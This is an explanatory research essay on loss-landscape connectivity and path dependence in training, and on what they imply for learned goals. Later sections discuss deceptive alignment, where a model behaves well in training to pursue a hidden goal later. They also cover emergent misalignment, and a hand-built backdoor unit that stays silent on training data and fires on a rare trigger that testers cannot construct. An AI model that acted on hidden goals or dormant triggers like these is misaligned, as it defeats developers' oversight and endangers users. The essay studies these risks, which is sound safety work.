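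Even if the copies compute different functions, they may still use the same algorithm with slightly different numbers. Nobody has reverse-engineered a pair of copies from this experiment to see whether changing one weight can change the algorithm a network learns.

### The line from start to finish

If the basin depends on such small disturbances, the starting weights can't determine it by themselves. An older experiment is consistent with this, though it might seem to suggest otherwise. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) measured the loss on the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones. In most of the seven models, the loss fell smoothly all the way. They concluded from this that these tasks are relatively easy to optimize.

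But the loss can fall smoothly from one starting point to several solutions. The earlier model, which computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ on data where the two inputs are always equal, has a loss proportional to $(w_1+w_2-1)^2$. One straight line from (0, 0) leads to (1, 0), which uses only the first input, and another leads to (0, 1), which uses only the second. At a fraction $t$ of the way along either line, the loss is proportional to $(1-t)^2$. The two loss curves are identical, so nobody could tell from them which input the finished model uses.

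Goodfellow and colleagues used a similarly small model, $w_1w_2x$, which should output 1 when $x=1$. The loss falls smoothly from (0, 0) to both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The straight line between these two solutions crosses a barrier, because both weights are zero at its midpoint.

They found barriers between real networks trained from different seeds too. They suggested that these networks had broken a symmetry in different ways at the start, but had not reached fundamentally different solutions. This was an early form of the view that minima are copies of one another.

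In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) replaced the initial weights of a simple MNIST network with other random weights that the training run had never visited. The loss still fell smoothly from there to the final weights, which showed that the slope isn't evidence of the path that training took.

They then changed how they trained image networks, mostly a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and recorded both the shape of the line and the final accuracy. Some of the results were:

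| Change | Loss from start to finish | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on ImageNet | No barrier | Higher |
| Removing BatchNorm | No barrier | Lower |
| A constant learning rate of 0.01 | Flat for most of the way | Higher |
| More weight decay | Flat for most of the way | Lower |

Both barrier-free lines and flat lines can thus occur with better or worse accuracy. If we can't use a line's shape to tell a more accurate network from a less accurate one, we probably can't use it to tell apart two equally accurate algorithms.

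Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, measured the loss along straight lines to the final weights from many points in training. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20, a barrier first appeared on lines starting at about step 16 of 62,560. It disappeared on lines starting after about 2,000 steps for ResNet-20 and 8,000 for VGG-16.

For ResNet-20, this is also about how late copies must split to end up connected. For VGG-16, copies that split after 1,000 steps already end up connected, although a barrier still separates the network from its own final weights at that stage. So the basin seems to be settled before the network reaches it. The comparison is rough because the 2,000 and 8,000 steps are based on loss, while the branching experiment used error and allowed it to rise by 2 points.

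### Starting from pretrained weights

Fine-tuning resembles a branching experiment in which the copies share a very long first stage and then switch to a new task, so we might expect all fine-tuned versions of a model to share a basin. Neyshabur and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on photographs, clip art, quick drawings and chest X-rays. They generally saw no barrier between two fine-tuned runs. Networks trained on the same tasks from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when both runs started from the same random weights.

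The pretrained pairs also shared more mistakes and had more similar features. They were usually much closer together. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks were 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two trained from random weights. Distance can't fully explain the barriers, though, because on the X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, yet only the networks trained from random weights had a barrier.

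To see how much pretraining was necessary, Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned from earlier pretraining checkpoints. The gain in training speed leveled off after about 10 epochs of pretraining, but accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about epoch 60. They interpret the leveling off as a sign that pretraining had entered its final basin. They base this interpretation on speed and accuracy rather than on loss barriers.

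The BERT text classifiers, whose clusters differ in the shortcuts they use on unfamiliar sentences, are the main exception. Juneja and colleagues followed the QQP networks through fine-tuning to see whether longer training would move them out of the smaller cluster. Some networks near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, while those nearer the middle of either cluster moved further in. So for most of these networks, an early checkpoint indicates the final cluster.

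Training the classifying layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network largely removes the BERT clusters. Juneja and colleagues attribute this to the layer's loss being convex while the rest of the network is frozen, so every run should settle in about the same place. The runs then begin full fine-tuning from almost the same point, instead of from different random classifying layers. If this explanation is right, the choice of cluster depends heavily on the first steps of fine-tuning, just as the choice of basin depends on the first steps of ordinary training.

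### Kirk's conjecture about longer pretraining

In 2023 Robert Kirk suggested that BERT differs from the image models because its pretraining stopped too early. He based this partly on RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer and whose fine-tuned versions form no clear clusters. Kirk thought that long pretraining makes one set of features clearly the most useful, so every fine-tuning run uses it. After shorter pretraining, several sets may seem about equally useful, and which one a run uses is down to chance.

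At the time, developers trained large language models on most of their text only once, which Kirk took to mean that these models were also far from fully trained. Fine-tuning them should then be path dependent, with different seeds producing models that work differently internally and behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. The conjecture also implies that longer pretraining would remedy this. Kirk limited the claim to reasonable learning rates, because a large enough rate can push any model out of its basin.

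The RoBERTa evidence was mixed from the beginning. Juneja and colleagues had found barriers between the RoBERTa networks about as large as BERT's, so the loss of clusters did not mean that the networks had become linearly connected.

*Effects of Pre-training and Fine-tuning Time on the Linear Connectivity*, a student project by Thaman, reports support for the conjecture in BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa. The evidence is very weak, because Thaman used two seeds per model and the difference between the two RoBERTa models could be due to their size. The measurements are also doubtful. Thaman's "improved" convexity gap is the largest convexity gap on any part of the line, which by definition equals the ordinary convexity gap of the whole line. Yet the reported changes in the two differ, for example 0.39 and 0.49 for BERT on MNLI.

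Kwok and colleagues ran a better test by fine-tuning one model from different stages of its own pretraining. Their image results fit Kirk's conjecture. They pretrained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and vice versa. Nudges of up to 1% produced barriers of at most 0.01 when fine-tuning started from late checkpoints, but when it started from very early ones, the barriers were more like those in networks trained from random weights.

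The language results contradict it. The researchers fine-tuned MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with saved checkpoints, from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 of pretraining. The last checkpoint led to the largest barriers on two of the five tasks: QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and RTE, in which it judges whether one text implies another. The last checkpoint isn't undertrained, since MultiBERT's pretraining went through its data about 100 times.

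Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a generative language model, on school mathematics problems from checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. More pretraining again made fine-tuning less stable in some cases.

They speculate that long pretraining fits a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle. In support, they note that MultiBERT's last checkpoint was less accurate on QNLI and RTE before fine-tuning. But QNLI has only two possible answers, and the three checkpoints scored between 44% and 54% on it. That is close to guessing, as expected before the classifying layer is trained, so the differences mean little. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint was the most accurate, at 91% compared with 89% and 84%, so it wasn't a worse starting point despite its larger barriers.

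A Vision Transformer given extra training on a second version of ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the same architecture without it. The longer training may not be the cause, because the extra stage also changed the training task.

These results are enough to reject the general rule that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning more stable. They don't establish the opposite rule, since each result averages only two runs and the pattern varied between tasks. They also leave part of Kirk's conjecture untested, because it mainly concerned how models behave on unfamiliar inputs, and this experiment measured barriers on the fine-tuning data. One could test that part by fine-tuning each MultiBERT checkpoint with many seeds and comparing the resulting models' scores on HANS. Kirk could still be right that fine-tuning large language models is path dependent, even if too little pretraining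 isn't the reason.

### Two training methods in one basin

A recent comparison of post-training methods, which developers use to improve a language model after pretraining, points towards a shared basin. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on four tasks in sequence with two methods, GRPO and evolution strategies. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question, scores them, and uses gradients to make the better answers more likely. Evolution strategies use no gradients. At each step, they create 30 randomly altered copies of the model, score each copy, and move the weights towards the alterations that scored well.

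After the first task, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far from the original model as GRPO had, in a direction almost perpendicular to GRPO's. Yet accuracy along the straight line between the two resulting models stayed close to or above the weighted average of their accuracies. Hoy and colleagues conclude that there is no loss barrier, but they measured accuracy rather than loss, and at only three points between the two models.

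They explain the long distance as random drift. Most directions in weight space hardly affect the task, so in those directions the alterations that scored well did so by luck, and the weights take a random walk. The expected squared distance is

$$\frac{\alpha^2 dT}{N},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $d$ the number of weights, $T$ the number of steps and $N$ the number of altered copies. With their values of $\alpha=0.00075$, $T=100$ and $N=30$, and $d$ equal to 4 billion, this predicts a distance of 86.6. The measured distance was 87.3. After all four tasks, or 400 steps, the prediction is 173.2 and the measured distance was 173.0. Nearly all of the movement was therefore irrelevant to the task, which helps explain why it produced no barrier.

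The experiment's setup also makes a barrier less likely. GRPO moved the weights only 1 to 2 units, so the line between the two trained models is nearly the same as the line from the evolution strategies model to the original. Moving along it mostly tests whether the random drift can be undone without harm. The experiment doesn't show that the models from two long, independent fine-tuning runs would be connected.

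The two models behaved differently on tasks outside their training, even though a low-loss line connected them on the trained tasks. Over the four stages, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Training on mathematics shifted the evolution strategies model's predictions on chemistry questions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.62, compared with 0.01 for GRPO, though such shifts varied a lot between seeds.

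## What follows for learned goals and the training path

A low-loss line joined Hoy and colleagues' two versions of Qwen3-4B, yet the versions differed on tests outside their training. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, worry about a more serious difference of this kind. Two models could behave equally well throughout training while pursuing different goals, and only one might keep behaving well afterward.

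If small details of training determine a model's goal, a developer who has produced one trustworthy model has learned little about the next one. If nearly every run leads to the same goal, the details matter less, but adjusting them won't fix a bad goal.

### What path dependence covers

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training, and mostly leaves open how strong it is. If it is strong, developers could check a half-trained model for dangerous goals while it is still simple enough to understand, and expect the result to hold for the finished model. But two companies using nearly the same training recipe could end up with models that have different goals. If path dependence is weak, the companies' models would be alike, but a late reorganization of the network could invalidate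 the early check.

The term covers several separate claims. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that they go together but offer no proof. Connectivity measurements bear on some of them much more than on others:

| Claim | What connectivity can show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds give different models | Whether the finished networks share a basin after alignment | Whether they behave differently |
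| The models fall into distinct clusters | Whether barriers sort many runs into groups | Whether each group behaves in its own way |
| A run stays in the cluster it enters early | How early two copies can split and still end up connected | Whether the behavior stays fixed too |
| A half-trained model predicts the finished one | Whether its basin is already settled | Whether anyone can read the final behavior from it |
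| Early circuits survive | Very little | Which circuits remain |

Experiments on copied networks come closest to testing the claim about stable clusters. Hebbar and Hubinger picture a network in a valley, where a small nudge fades and a large one pushes the network over a ridge permanently. The barriers that Kwok and colleagues measured fit this picture halfway through training, when only large nudges mattered, but not at the start. The barriers also don't show whether the nudged networks had come to behave differently.

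Connectivity is least informative about whether circuits survive training. As grokking shows, a low-loss path from an early network to a late one is not evidence that the early circuits are still there.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence of low path dependence at a coarse level. It compares small language models that saw their training data in four orders, and reports that all went through the same phases but spent different amounts of time in each. The study fitted one statistical model to all four orders, which makes shared phases easier to find. However, an order that led to truly different development could still have had its own phases.

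One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post argued that path dependence probably varies between training methods. They also pointed out that low path dependence is much harder to prove than high. Two runs that behave differently are enough to show that the path matters, but showing that it doesn't would require models that are equivalent on nearly all inputs.

In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023), Robert Kirk suggested that if a training process always produces linearly connected models, we can treat it as roughly path independent. He based this on work by Lubana and colleagues, which he read as showing that linearly connected networks use similar mechanisms. But Conjecture 1 is the converse of that claim, and Kirk's inference can fail even for the earlier two-weight model, whose linearly connected solutions rely on different inputs.

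### Deceptive alignment with and without path dependence

The best-known argument that uses this distinction comes from Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training only as a means to some other goal that it can pursue later. Hubinger assumes that training eventually becomes demanding enough that any successful model must fully understand what its developers want. Three kinds of model then behave identically in training:

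- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal built in.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned model has a different long-term goal and does what the developers want for the sake of that goal.

Under high path dependence, the goal a network learns depends on which small improvements training finds and in what order. Hubinger expects a network to begin with proxies, rough stand-ins for the intended goal. In one game, the coin always lay at the right edge of the screen, and the network learned to go right rather than to get the coin. He also expects a network to learn about the world during this time, and eventually about its own training.

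To become internally aligned, a network would have to perfect its proxies before it learned about its training. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because each refinement of a proxy helps less than the one before, and most of the early gains come from learning about the world. At some point the network will therefore represent what the developers want more accurately than its proxies do.

Training can use this knowledge in two ways. It can replace the proxies with a pointer to the network's own understanding of what the developers want. The pointer has to be exactly right, though, and Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which may not be its mother. Training can also turn the existing proxies into long-term goals. A model whose long-term goal is to collect coins, and which understands training, has a reason to do exactly what the developers want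 for now. Hubinger considers this the smaller change, with an immediate benefit. After it, any long-term goal leads to the same behavior in training, so training stops correcting the goal.

Under low path dependence, the training path doesn't matter, and general biases determine which model training produces. Hubinger considers two, a bias toward algorithms that take few bits to specify in the weights and a bias toward algorithms that need little computation to run. Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptive models all need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in how many bits it takes to specify their goals. An internally aligned model must store the whole intended goal, while a corrigibly aligned model must store a reliable pointer to it. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including the simplest one. If each extra bit halves a solution's probability,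 a goal that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times as likely.

The bias toward speed makes deception less likely, because a deceptive model needs extra reasoning to arrive at good behavior. Hubinger expects this to help only a little, since networks just large enough to fit their training data tend to do badly on new data.

He concludes that training favors deception by default in both cases, so path dependence mainly changes his reasons for expecting it. In the comments, he put the chance of eventually getting deception at about 90% if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, and about 70% if they keep scaling up GPT-style language modeling, though he asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

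All of his evidence about which case applies concerns how well models do tasks, rather than what goals they learn. For high path dependence, he cites McCoy and colleagues' BERT classifiers and the fact that identical reinforcement learning runs can succeed or fail. For low path dependence, he cites grokking and research suggesting that gradient descent finds particular solutions about as often as random sampling of weights would.

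### Objections

In a comment on Hubinger's post, Kirk criticized both versions of the argument. Against the path-dependent version, he doubted that extending a proxy into a long-term goal is a small step, because the network must already be able to plan over long periods. He also doubted that a gap would open between the network's knowledge and its proxies. He argued that a network would develop a good representation of the training goal mainly because that representation was useful as a target, so the knowledge and the goal should improve together.

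Kirk argued against the simplicity version that a deceptive model also needs a pointer to the training goal, because it has to know what to imitate. An aligned model could use the same pointer as its goal, so the deceptive model would save few bits or none. Hubinger had answered a similar question during the talk by saying that a deceptive model can work out what the developers want in its activations each time it runs, without storing it in its weights. They therefore disagree about whether an aligned model must store something that a deceptive model can compute. I don't see why only the aligned model should have to store it if both have the same world knowledge to draw on, but nobody has measured this in a trained network.

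In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton accepts that order matters but expects a safer order. He argues that a model is very unlikely to become deceptive if it understands the intended goal before it becomes strongly goal-directed. He also thinks a model is very unlikely to develop long-term goals or awareness of its own situation during pretraining. Hubinger partly agrees about pretraining, since predicting text is a simple goal that a network might learn correctly at once. Researchers could in principle use checkpoints to determine which property comes first, if they had reliable tests for each.

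In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Joe Carlsmith points out that arguments about SGD's path may not matter, because training might favor or disfavor deceptive models whatever route it takes. He also questions whether playing along with training would protect a model's goal from further training; if not, the model would have much less reason to do it. He still finds the possibility of deceptive models worrying. In his summary of the larger report, *Scheming AIs*, he writes that once a model understands its situation, making it deceptive may be the easiest way for SGD to improve it, and that tests may not reveal the change.

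Another objection concerns the training data. Hubinger had used networks that classify objects by color instead of shape to illustrate a built-in preference of training. The commenter TurnTrout replied that image networks tend to rely on texture because developers crop the training pictures so tightly that few whole shapes remain. With looser crops, the networks learn shapes. Hubinger answered that the data and the preferences of the training method both matter and can't be ranked. Wang and Murfet's experiment with parentheses fits that answer well, since changing the training strings made all 100 models count parentheses.

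### An algorithm that grows unseen

*Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* uses grokking to give a different warning, that training may already be building a second algorithm while the first still controls the network's answers. The post speculates that the second could be an agent with different goals. If it could achieve a lower loss than the well-behaved algorithm, it might slowly form and eventually take over. Researchers using interpretability tools might mistake its early stages for noise. Widening the basin of the well-behaved algorithm would not necessarily prevent this, because the network could move down the slopes toward both algorithms at once.

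The weak point is what drives the second algorithm's growth. Gradient descent strengthens something only if it already lowers the training loss a little. In the earlier example with loss $100u^2+v^2$, the second algorithm made steady progress because every bit of $v$ helped by itself. Suppose instead that it has ten parts and helps only when all of them work, so that its share of the loss is

$$(1-a_1a_2\cdots a_{10})^2,$$

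where each $a_i$ runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete). When every part is a tenth complete, the slope for each is about two billionths, and growth practically stops. A planner with its own goals may be closer to this case than to the other. Hebbar and Hubinger list the difficulty of building such long chains, whose parts aren't useful separately, as a possible cause of high path dependence. The parts could still grow if ordinary tasks needed them, and many tasks do need planning.

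Evidence from outside grokking would have to come from networks with less spare capacity. One approach, suggested in the post, is to reverse-engineer a finished algorithm in such a network and find out when it began to form. Finding parts of the algorithm in earlier checkpoints would be a start, but those parts might have served another purpose at the time. A stronger test would be to delete them early in training and see whether the takeover is delayed or prevented. To test the claim about goals, researchers could train an agent on tasks where two goals nearly always coincide but the second gives a slightly lower loss, and track both from the start of training.

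Baherwani and colleagues' work on Pythia already offers a little support. Most of what an earlier checkpoint lacked was the later attention patterns, so much of the other machinery must have been in place before the model showed the skill. That machinery may have been serving other skills, and nothing about it suggests a second goal.

### Misaligned behavior under different schedules

Nobody has a reliable way to read a goal from a language model's weights, so experiments measure behavior instead. Many recent experiments study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

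*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for a minimum where a model learns the narrow task without the broader misalignment. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 steps, using learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one run had a lower training loss and a better alignment score. A large gap would suggest that the better run had found a different kind of minimum.

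The largest gaps were 10 to 19 points on a 100-point scale with 24 test questions, but only 1.5 to 4.1 points with the largest sets, of 200 and 320 questions. The gaps probably shrank because the largest difference among many pairs is partly due to chance, which has less effect when there are more questions. Runs with lower training loss generally gave worse answers on unrelated questions, regardless of schedule.

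Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached one minimum, or several that are equally misaligned. They don't report measurements of the loss barriers between runs, so their results don't show which happened. The experiment also covers only one model and one dataset, and it uses only LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The cyclic schedules produced very similar loss curves when they shared a learning rate, so the runs may have had little chance to diverge.

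The starting model did affect the fine-tuned one. Its activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores between questions.

Models with the same overall score can also behave differently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models and thirteen harmful datasets, and measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately. Some fine-tuned models had nearly the same overall rate of misalignment but quite different mixtures of behaviors. Two of Zhang and colleagues' runs could likewise have had the same average score but done different things wrong.

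### How much the seed changes

The random seed seems to affect how badly a model behaves more than whether it behaves badly. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, with five seeds for each combination. In every case, the models complied with substantially more harmful requests after fine-tuning. In the most extreme case, a version of Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% or 82% of requests, depending on the seed.

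Some of that 9-point gap is noise. With 440 requests in the test, a score near 78% has a standard deviation of up to 2 points from randomness in the answers. Five tests of the same model would typically span up to about 4.6 points. The 9-point gap is also the widest among many settings, so the typical effect of the seed is smaller.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the effects of the random seed, pretraining and fine-tuning data on 32 cognitive biases. One such bias is choosing differently when the same odds are given as survival or as mortality. Fine-tuning OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each changed the bias scores a little. They also fine-tuned each model on the other's data, and found that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

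This suggests that the path through pretraining matters more than the path through fine-tuning, but OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and data as well as in seed. Itzhak and colleagues also assume, without testing it, that the seed changes only how a bias appears and not the underlying tendency.

The order of training stages may matter more than the seed. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) swapped the last two stages, and the two models differed by 2.5 to 3.2 times the spread among three seeds. Each order was run only once, so the difference could still be chance. Such measurements are also fragile. In the same study, one unchanged model failed a social bias test under eight arrangements of the answer options and passed under two.

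All these experiments start from finished pretrained models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also varied the pretraining seed. They gave a teacher model a preference for some animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on them. The student often picked up the preference, although the numbers never mentioned animals. For Pythia models with 160 million weights, the results were:

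| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

(The gain is the rise in the probability of naming the animal. The controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model.)

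In Pythia, two models are much more responsive to each other's hidden signals if they started from the same weights. But some of the effect remained when the starting weights differed, and in OLMo models, sharing starting weights helped no more than sharing a collection of training text. Some of the transfer may not depend on similar internals, since 40% to 92% of it remained in Pythia when Tang and colleagues kept only how often each number appeared.

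Dispositions from earlier training can also outlast later stages. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes 2026 work by Tice and colleagues, who found that training on documents about misaligned AI before the final stages made models behave worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested seven methods of consistency training, which teaches a model to answer consistently, on 108 deliberately misaligned models. Results varied widely, and the training sometimes strengthened the bad behavior. Similarly, Lubana and colleagues found that a network can still rely on a planted cue after ordinary fine-tuning.

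### Lines between safe and harmful models

Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly measured connectivity between misaligned models in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*. They found that models fine-tuned on different harmful tasks are linearly connected and that mixtures of them stay harmful. Fine-tuning had also moved the models' weights in similar directions.

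Other studies found similar changes inside such models. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that removing a direction identified in one model's activations also reduced misalignment in other models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their contribution to misalignment, and three of the top five locations were the same in every fine-tuned model.

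Arturi and colleagues also found a smooth path from the original model to the misaligned ones, with harmful behavior increasing along it. No loss barrier seems to separate the safe model from the harmful ones, so the harmful models don't appear to have a basin of their own. Low-loss lines can therefore connect models with opposite dispositions as well as models with similar ones.

Reinforcement learning gives a similar result. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained copies of LLaMA-7B to maximize different rewards. For news summaries, one reward favored completeness and the other factual accuracy. On the line between the two trained models' weights, each reward was at least as high as the weighted average of its values at the ends. Training towards different objectives therefore does not have to produce a barrier, though these two objectives were fairly similar,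 since both rewarded good summaries.

Fine-tuning methods that barely move the weights make such connections likely in any case. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that barriers between LoRA models grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35, even when the models were trained long enough to overfit badly. The paper takes this as a sign that the models never left the pretrained basin. Under a stricter standard, which requires barriers close to zero, many of them may have left it.

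A "safety basin" is defined by a model's behavior, not its training loss. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the term for a connected region of weights in which safe behavior holds, and reports that safety collapses abruptly at the edge, where the training loss need not rise. Harm can increase smoothly along one line even if there are sharp edges elsewhere, because the edges depend on the direction in which the weights move.

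### Differences that appear only in rare situations

A barrier-free line can join a harmless network to one with a hidden trigger. Suppose a ReLU network has a unit whose weights are all zero. A second network differs only in this unit, whose incoming weights and threshold keep it inactive on every training input. The unit activates only on one special input, where it changes the network's answer.

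At a fraction $t$ of the way from the first network to the second, the unit's incoming weights and threshold are both $t$ times their final values. The unit therefore outputs zero on all the training inputs, and the loss is constant along the line. On the special input, its effect grows as $t^2$ until it controls the answer. Gradient descent wouldn't build this unit, because a ReLU unit that always outputs zero in training receives no gradient. But someone could add it deliberately, and a general ability to plan could have a similar effect if it led to ordinary behavior in ordinary circumstances.

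Including the special input in the data hardly helps if the input is rare enough. Suppose it appears once in ten million inputs and raises the loss on that input by 10. The average loss then rises by a millionth, far too little to notice in a barrier measurement. A test on a million random inputs has a 90% chance of missing it, while a system that handles a billion requests would receive it about a hundred times.

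When a commenter suggested that testers deliberately look for the dangerous situations, Hubinger replied that a situation can be easier to recognize than to create. For example, a model's dangerous behavior could be triggered by the factors of some enormous number. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers who can't factor the number couldn't create that situation.

Conjecture 1 doesn't solve this problem even if it is true. If an honest model and a deceptive one respond alike to every change researchers can make to the data, the conjecture predicts no barrier between them after accounting for symmetries, just as it would for two honest models.
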